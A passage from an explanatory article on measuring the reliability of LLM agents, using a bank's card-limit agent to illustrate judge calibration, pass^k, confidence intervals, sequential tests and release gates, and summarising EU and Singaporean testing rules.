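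The same problem can reverse a comparison between two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma was truly 4.8 points better, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both models widened that deficit to 33.0 points, with an interval far from zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (an index of 0.09) but was considerably better with Qwen's (0.38).

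Many teams also keep a fixed set of labelled conversations and have the judge regrade it from time to time. This is a good way to notice that the provider has changed the judge. It can't reveal errors the judge makes only on conversations from a new version of the agent, because the fixed set contains none of them.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a small labelled sample with a large number of judge verdicts, without assuming that the judge's error rates are the same for every version. To estimate a defect rate, the tester would:

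1. Have the judge grade every conversation. Suppose it flags 10% of 2,000.
2. Choose 200 of these conversations at random and have people label them.
3. Compare the two on the labelled sample. Suppose people find defects in 7% and the judge flags 11%, so the judge's rate is 4 points too high.
4. Subtract those 4 points from the judge's overall rate, which gives 6%.

This works because the sample is random, so on average the judge's rate is wrong by the same amount in the sample as in the full set, whatever causes its mistakes.

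A refinement called PPI++ also decides how much weight to give the judge:

estimated rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The software picks the λ that makes the estimate as precise as possible. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the best λ in this example is about 0.5, and the estimate is 7% + 0.5 × (10% − 11%) = 6.5%. As Youden's index approaches zero, λ does too, so a bad judge has little effect on the estimate. Rogan–Gladen divides by the index, so a bad judge can make its estimate very imprecise.

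With that judge, a true defect rate of 6.7%, 2,000 conversations and 200 random labels, the approximate margins of error are:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.8 points |

In this example, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the judge altogether.

PPI++ narrows the confidence interval much less when the tester compares two versions. People then label both versions' results on the same random set of tasks, and the tester estimates the difference between them. In Li's coding comparisons, with 80 labelled tasks, the 95% interval was 14.9 points wide with labels alone and 14.2 with PPI++, about 5% narrower. Ordinary PPI widened it to 19.8. PPI++ narrowed the interval by 13% on AgentRewardBench and by very little on τ-bench.

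The judge saves little labelling because successive versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Those tasks contribute nothing to the difference, so the judge helps only if it can tell which version succeeded on the tasks where just one did. Judges were less accurate on these tasks. In one of Li's planning examples, detecting a 5-point difference on a suite of 300 tasks takes 217 labelled pairs without a judge and 202 with one.

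### The case for calibrated judges

Correcting a judge's scores is still better than reporting them raw in many settings. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, 95% intervals based on raw verdicts almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They then used GPT-4.1 mini to judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred, with human labels for a tenth of the answer pairs. The corrected intervals for six models contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials.

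The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid even if defects are more common in the labelled set than in the test, because it uses separate judge error rates for defective and clean conversations. As long as those two rates stayed the same, the bank could add extra difficult scenarios to its labelled set, or use one labelled set to test several mixes of scenarios. PPI instead requires a random sample of the conversations being tested, or weights that correct for uneven sampling.

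Lee and colleagues work out when a calibrated judge gives a less uncertain estimate of the defect rate than human labels alone, assuming that judge verdicts cost nothing. A judge that correctly classifies 90% of defective conversations and 90% of clean ones does so only when the true defect rate is between 17% and 83%. If it correctly classifies 95% of each, the range is 6% to 94%. An agent that is nearly ready for release should have a defect rate below both ranges. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot preferences was good enough to help at any defect rate, though GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

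*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, constrained maximum likelihood, for making better use of a few human labels. The method finds the defect rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that together best explain the human labels and the judge's verdicts. It restricts the judge's two rates to ranges calculated from the labelled conversations, so that a few unusual labels can't produce an absurd estimate. Compared with PPI++ and similar methods, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Estimating the rates separately for conversations where the judge was more and less confident reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

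The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled results come from the same system and that the judge's errors are independent, with constant rates within each group. The true rates should also lie within the permitted ranges. Shen and colleagues show that if testers fix the judge's rates at wrong values, the resulting bias remains no matter how much data they collect. When defects are rare, an error in the false-alarm rate matters most. Their experiments used toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, so the size of the gain for long agent conversations is unknown.

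Some judges may also be stable enough between versions for an old calibration to be reused. On the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 graded before it became unavailable, reusing the old version's calibration raised its average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

But a tester can't know that a judge's error rates have stayed the same without labelling some of the new version's conversations, which cancels much of the labelling saved. Fiedler recommends measuring Youden's index separately for each system and checking whether the difference could be zero, but passing this check doesn't guarantee that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, one judge's two indices were statistically indistinguishable and the models were almost equally accurate, yet a shared correction put one model 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. If the tester has to label the new version anyway,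 PPI++ is the better default, because it uses those labels directly and doesn't depend on constant error rates.

### When to rely on the judge

A model judge is enough on its own when a wrong verdict does little harm. During development, an engineer can use one to discard the worst of ten prompts or to choose which transcripts to read first. Testers can also use it to check whether a known fault has returned, if they have confirmed that it detects that fault in copies of real conversations. Its verdicts can support a broad conclusion when the difference is far larger than its errors could explain, such as a fall in flagged conversations from 40% to 5%, provided people have checked some of the new passes.

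Deciding whether to replace the current agent requires an audit. The tester draws scenarios at random, runs both versions on them and has people or code establish the correct result for each. Li treats 40 scenarios as a rough minimum for planning, since PPI++ intervals from 20 were too narrow. At the bank, code can compare the final limits, so people only need to check criteria such as the identity rule. The judge's verdicts on the remaining scenarios may then narrow the interval a little. The bank should publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each version next to the result, along with the number of labels used to estimate them.

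People should do all the grading if the judge's index is close to zero, or if they have found too few real defects to measure the judge's sensitivity. They should also do all of it when one missed defect could cause serious harm and there are few relevant conversations. For example, if the agent changed an account in 200 of the bank's test conversations and each takes five minutes to read, one person can check them all against the identity rule in about 17 hours.

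## How many runs to make and when to release

Suppose the bank has 50 scenarios and its agent passes each one 98% of the time. If the release rule requires every scenario to pass, the agent will meet it only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). The rule works for ordinary software, where a failed test nearly always means a fault, but here it usually blocks a sound agent. Engineers soon learn that a failure often disappears on a second try, so they rerun the suite until everything passes, and the rule no longer blocks bad agents either.

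A good average can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. An agent that succeeds in 90% of attempts at a task has a 0.9⁸ = 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. If eight customers in Maria Keller's position ask for a higher limit on the same day, the agent will probably fail at least one of them.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two similar-looking measures describe repeated attempts. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

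pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as writing a program that comes with tests. pass^k suits customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and may not notice that it went wrong.

The tester doesn't know p, but can run a scenario n times and count the successes, c. The standard estimate is

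pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With 9 successes in 10 runs and k = 4, it gives 126/210 = 0.60. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 0.66, and this shortcut is too high on average. But the standard estimate is zero whenever there are fewer than k successes, so it can't separate a poor agent from a hopeless one on hard tasks. For that reason, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which presents Microsoft's ThinkingBox benchmark, reports the shortcut. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the standard estimate is valid only if earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones, so the tester has to restore Keller's records before every run.

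The tester should calculate pass^k for each scenario and then average the results. If an agent always succeeds in half of the scenarios and succeeds 80% of the time in the other half, its average success rate is 90%. Its pass^8 is 58%, which is higher than the 43% obtained by raising 90% to the eighth power, because its failures are concentrated in half of the scenarios.

Real results show the same pattern. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems. One agent had a success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every problem had been equally hard, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 only 0.5%. The agent therefore solves some problems reliably and others almost never, while its results on the rest vary from run to run.

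### How consistent current agents are

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measured consistency in 15 models by running each task five times at temperature zero. The tasks were 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that an earlier audit had found free of errors, and 165 from GAIA. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. (The first version of the paper, from February 2026, contained a mistake in this calculation, which the current version corrects.)

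Outcome consistency was low for all the models. They tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Across 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. The newest models in the study came out in mid-2026, so these results don't cover the current leading models.

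An agent that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score of 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Five runs per task also make agents look slightly more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, not 0.

### What a limited number of runs can show

If the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, its true success rate may not be 90%. The 95% confidence interval is 79% to 96%, calculated with Wilson's method, which works well for small samples. The interval narrows to 83–94% with 90 successes in 100 runs, and to 85–93% with 180 in 200. Halving its width takes about four times as many runs.

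When no run fails, a simpler calculation gives the upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is r, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

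If the bank handles 20,000 requests for account changes a month, a failure rate of 0.1% means 20 failures a month. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million conversations without a failure. If a rule is important enough to require a rate that low, the bank needs code that enforces it as well as tests.

### More runs or more scenarios

Running the same scenario again gives less information than running a new one. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out by how much. With M scenarios and N runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

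τ²/M + q/(M × N)

Here τ² measures how much the true success probability varies between scenarios, and q is the average of p(1 − p), the random variation between runs of the same scenario. Extra runs shrink only the second term.

In one paper's simulated example, 20 tasks run 20 times each gave an average success rate of 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 results as independent tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, which makes the estimate look almost three times as precise as it is. By the paper's formula, running 400 different tasks once each would give a standard error of 2.5 points.

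The rule of three has the same limitation. Suppose the bank's agent obeys the identity rule in all 600 test conversations, ten for each of 60 scenarios. If its failures are random, their rate in those scenarios is probably below 0.5%. But if failure depends entirely on what the customer writes, the bank has tested only 60 kinds of customer, and the agent could still fail with up to 5% of the kinds it might meet.

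Repeated runs are still necessary to estimate pass^k, reproduce an intermittent failure and compare versions on a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, temperature and supporting software. They ran each combination ten times on all 500 problems, and the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the differences. If two agents are each run once, a 2-point improvement from one to the other could therefore easily be noise. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a real improvement of 2 points typically takes nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36.

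### Detecting a fall from 90% to 80%

Suppose the bank wants to know whether a new version's success rate has dropped from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of catching a drop of that size. These choices correspond to 1.645 and 1.282 standard deviations of the normal distribution.

If the bank knows that the old rate is 90%, it needs

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.282 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1]² ≈ 101 runs

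of the new version. Usually it doesn't know the old rate exactly, because that also comes from a test. If it has to estimate both rates, it needs

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 214 runs

of each version. Smaller declines take far more. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% with the same error rates takes about 745 runs of each version. A team that runs 20 conversations after every edit to a prompt will notice a disaster, but it won't notice a moderate decline.

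### AgentAssay: three verdicts and early stopping

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents an open-source tool that applies this kind of statistics to agents and plugs into pytest, a popular program for running software tests. The tool passes an agent if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the required rate, fails it if the whole interval is below that rate, and otherwise reports the result as inconclusive. If the required rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs, the result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs but a pass after 200.

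The tool can also stop early with a sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. For a required rate of 90%, an unacceptable rate of 80% and the error rates above, it works as follows:

1. Start with a score of 0.
2. After each successful run, subtract ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.118. After each failed run, add ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693.
3. Stop with a pass if the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25, or with a fail if it rises to ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89. Otherwise, make another run.

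Twenty successes in a row end the test with a pass, and five failures in a row end it with a fail. In between, each failure cancels about six successes. The test takes about 54 runs on average if the true rate is 90% or 80%, which is roughly half of the fixed number. It takes longest, about 80 runs, when the true rate is near 85%. (Bhardwaj's worked example gives 34 runs for an agent at 80%, but the formula in the paper gives 54.)

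With Wald's limits, the tester can check the score after every run. A tester who instead recalculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval after each run and stops at the first favourable result will be wrong much more than 5% of the time.

AgentAssay's rule for comparing two versions fails the new one only if the observed decline is statistically significant and reaches a chosen minimum. If the minimum is 10 points and the true decline is exactly 10 points, the observed decline will fall short about half the time, however many runs the tester makes. Those comparisons are inconclusive, so the rule can't reach the 90% detection rate that the paper derives for it. A bank that wants to catch a 10-point decline should set the minimum well below 10 points.

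For a whole suite, AgentAssay recommends release if every scenario passes and the tests cover enough of the agent's behaviour. It blocks the release if any scenario fails, and sends everything else to a person. With 50 scenarios and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, a sound agent would set off at least one alarm 92% of the time. Bhardwaj therefore uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires much stronger evidence when there are many tests. With 50 scenarios, the clearest failure has to reach a significance level of 0.001 instead of 0.05. This limits false alarms, but real declines then take more runs to detect. Most teams would do better to test the success rate of the whole suite, and use individual scenarios to find out what went wrong.

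### What the savings figures mean

Bhardwaj evaluated AgentAssay with 7,605 runs of five models on shopping, customer-support and coding tasks, at a total cost of $227. The runs were short. In the main set, they averaged between 106 and 561 tokens, depending on the model, whereas a conversation with the bank's agent can run to many thousands. These are the main results:

| Method | Runs per check | Reported saving | Reported detection rate |
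|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | – | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | 77.6% | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | 79.5% | 86% |
| Full system | 0 | 100% | 94% |

The sequential test stopped after exactly 22 runs every time because every run succeeded, and with no failures the stopping point depends only on the test's settings. The 77.6% reduction in runs therefore applies to a perfect agent on easy tasks. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the reduction would be closer to half.

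A fingerprint is a list of 14 numbers that describe a run, including which tools the agent used, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and how much it cost. AgentAssay compares the fingerprints of two sets of runs and reports whether they differ. This could be useful because an agent that suddenly makes twice as many tool calls is worth checking even if it still passes.

The experiment doesn't show how well fingerprints detect faults, though. Success rates stayed at 100%, so the first two methods had no decline to find, and their 0% isn't a failure. Bhardwaj also planted no faults, but says that experiments with planted ones are in preparation. Without a known change, nobody can tell how many of the 86% were real detections rather than false alarms. The paper also gives two figures for fingerprints, 86% and 79%, and two for the full system, 94% and 98%.

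The full system saves 100% because it analyses existing transcripts and makes no new runs. If the bank adds a criterion against reading phone numbers aloud, for example, it can apply it to last month's transcripts without running the agent again. But if an engineer edits the agent's prompt, those transcripts don't show how the edited agent behaves. Bhardwaj acknowledges this in a theorem stating that comparing versions requires new runs of the new version. The old version's runs can be reused, so the realistic saving for a release decision is about half, provided that the simulated customer, the tools and the grading haven't changed since.

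### A release gate for the bank agent

A release gate should be in writing before the tests begin, or the team will be tempted to choose a threshold that the new version happens to meet. The following gate is an illustration, and its figures would depend on the bank:

| Part | Evidence | Result needed for release |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Conventional tests of the parser, tools and permissions | All pass |
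| Zero-tolerance rules | 600 conversations with the new version in which such a rule comes into play | No confirmed violation |
| Success rate | 400 other scenarios, each run with the new and the current version | The new version is less than 5 points worse, with 95% confidence |
| Human reading | Every suspected violation and 100 random passes | No serious defect that the criteria missed |

The zero-tolerance rules include the identity rule, the 24-hour rule and the ban on reading out card details. One confirmed violation blocks the release, whatever the success rate, because it proves that the agent can break the rule. A person checks each suspected violation first, because model judges raise false alarms.

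A version that breaks a rule in 0.5% of these conversations has a 5% chance of passing. If the team reran an unchanged version after each failure, that chance would rise to about 40% over ten tries. The gate should therefore require the team to change the agent before any retest and to record every attempt.

The success rate needs a statistical comparison instead. Both versions face the same scenarios, starting records and simulated customers, which removes most of the variation caused by differences in scenario difficulty. Suppose both versions pass 330 of the 400 scenarios and both fail 22, while the new version alone passes 23 and the current version alone passes 25. The new version is 0.5 points worse, with a standard error of about √(23 + 25)/400 = 1.7 points. The 95% interval runs from 3.9 points worse to 2.9 points better, so the new version passes this part of the gate.

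Only the 48 scenarios with different results affect this comparison. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, also uses only the pairs whose results differ. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies it to repeated runs by counting a task as solved only if the agent succeeds every time. The bank could do the same for its most common requests, where dependable service matters most.

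The team should also look at the scenarios that got worse. When Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on 104 banking-support tasks, its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but it did worse on 28 tasks. Some of those declines will be due to chance, so the tester should rerun such scenarios several times before reporting a fault. If ten of the 25 scenarios that only the current version passes involve customers with an out-of-date phone number, the bank needs to fix a problem that the average doesn't show.

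The tester needs a rule for inconclusive results, because with 400 scenarios, a new version that is exactly as good as the current one will satisfy the success-rate requirement only about four times in five. If the whole interval is below −5 points, the new version fails. If the interval includes −5, the tester runs 400 new scenarios and analyses all 800 together. If the result is still unclear, the bank keeps the current version. Limiting the analysis to these two planned checks of a 95% interval keeps the chance of releasing a version that is 5 points worse to about 5% at most, which adding scenarios until the result looks good would not do.

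AgentAssay instead sends inconclusive results to a person. This is reasonable if that person has new information, such as the transcripts, but less so if they have nothing new to go on and are only trying to meet a deadline.

At an assumed cost of 50 cents per conversation, including the simulated customer and the judge, the first 1,400 conversations cost $700 and the second batch adds $400. Reading 100 transcripts takes a little over eight hours. If this is too much for every small edit, the bank can use the sequential test on a few dozen conversations during development and save the full gate for releases.

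A first release has no current version to compare with, so the bank has to set a minimum success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* recommends minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a restricted pilot to normal service, and stricter ones for agents that work without supervision. A success rate of 90% may be good enough if a clerk approves every change the agent proposes, but if the agent acts alone, the other 10% of customers get a wrong limit or no answer.

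### When a team tunes to its own tests

Suppose engineers try 20 versions of a prompt on the same 100 scenarios, and all 20 have a true success rate of 90%. By chance, the best of them will score about 95%. They will choose that version and report an improvement of 5 points, but on new scenarios it will score about 90% again.

Tuning can also produce real improvements that help only with the tests. If an engineer sees that the agent fails with Maria Keller's old phone number, they might add a sentence to the prompt about customers who have recently changed their number. Keller's scenario then passes, but the agent still fails when a customer has recently changed their email address.

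The usual protection is to keep two sets of scenarios. Engineers can use the development set freely, but they don't see the held-out set, which the bank uses only at the release gate because each use reveals a little about it. When the tester shows the engineers a failed held-out conversation so they can fix the fault, that scenario moves to the development set and the tester writes a replacement. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* similarly recommends generating tests with changing names, formats and faults instead of relying on a fixed list.

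If the same model writes both the tuning and held-out scenarios and plays all the customers, the agent may become tuned to that model's polite, forthcoming customers without the held-out scenarios revealing it. Some of the held-out scenarios should therefore come from a different source, such as real complaints or a second user model.

### Failures after release

Real customers will find failures that the tests missed. The bank can turn each one into a test much as it would a failure found by an adversarial customer, but the tester replaces the real customer's personal details with invented ones. After the repair, the scenario goes into the development set and a few variants with different facts and wording go into the held-out set.

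It is also worth finding out why the tests missed the failure. The policy may have had a gap, the scenarios may not have covered the situation, the simulated customer may have been too cooperative, or the judge may have passed a bad conversation. Adding a scenario fixes only the missing coverage. If the judge was wrong, the tester also needs to check the other conversations it passed.

The bank should also keep testing after release, because a provider may update the model without notice. In a hypothetical example from Bhardwaj, a support agent sends 93% of requests to the right department on Monday but 71% on Wednesday. With the limits above, a scheduled sequential test would catch a fall that large after about 25 runs on average. A daily check therefore needs few runs, but it will occasionally raise a false alarm, so the tester should repeat a failed check before alerting anyone.

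### What the law and official guidance ask

The European Union's AI Act has the most specific legal requirement. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them before they go on the market or into service. Providers must define the metrics and probabilistic thresholds before testing, and these must suit the system's purpose. The article doesn't give any numbers.

This requirement doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the Act, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it entered into force three days later and postponed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a federation of European leasing associations, reports that the date for high-risk systems built into products is 2 August 2028.

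The bank's agent probably isn't high-risk in its present form. The stand-alone category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but raising the daily cash limit on a debit card isn't a credit decision. If the bank later lets the agent decide on overdrafts or loans, Article 9 would probably apply. The Act's transparency obligations apply sooner. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that they generally apply from 2 August 2026, with a limited exception. They include telling people they are dealing with an AI system, and the bank can add this requirement to its expectations and test it like any other rule.

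Singapore's guidance is voluntary and more practical. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) comes from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which drew on tests by more than 30 companies and comments from more than 60. It has three steps:

1. Identify the relevant risks, decide how much testing they need and set thresholds.
2. Test the application's outputs as a whole, then its components, such as filters and the system prompt.
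3. Decide whether the results meet the thresholds, and what to fix if they don't.

The kit covers five risks: inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data and attacks through prompts. For undesirable content and data leaks, it also recommends checking whether the application has become too cautious to be helpful. The bank already contains legitimate counterparts to the adversarial scenarios for this check.

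IMDA rejects a single threshold for all applications, because a system that helps with medical diagnosis needs to be more accurate than one that answers general enquiries. Each organisation has to set its own. Huo and colleagues report that teams choose acceptable failure rates project by project.

The kit mainly covers applications that produce text, such as question-answering and summarising tools, and leaves agents for future versions. It would help the bank test whether its agent leaks card details, but it is less useful for testing whether the agent changes the right record at the right time. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* lists a separate Singaporean framework for agents, updated in May 2026, that focuses on managing their risks and keeping people accountable for them.
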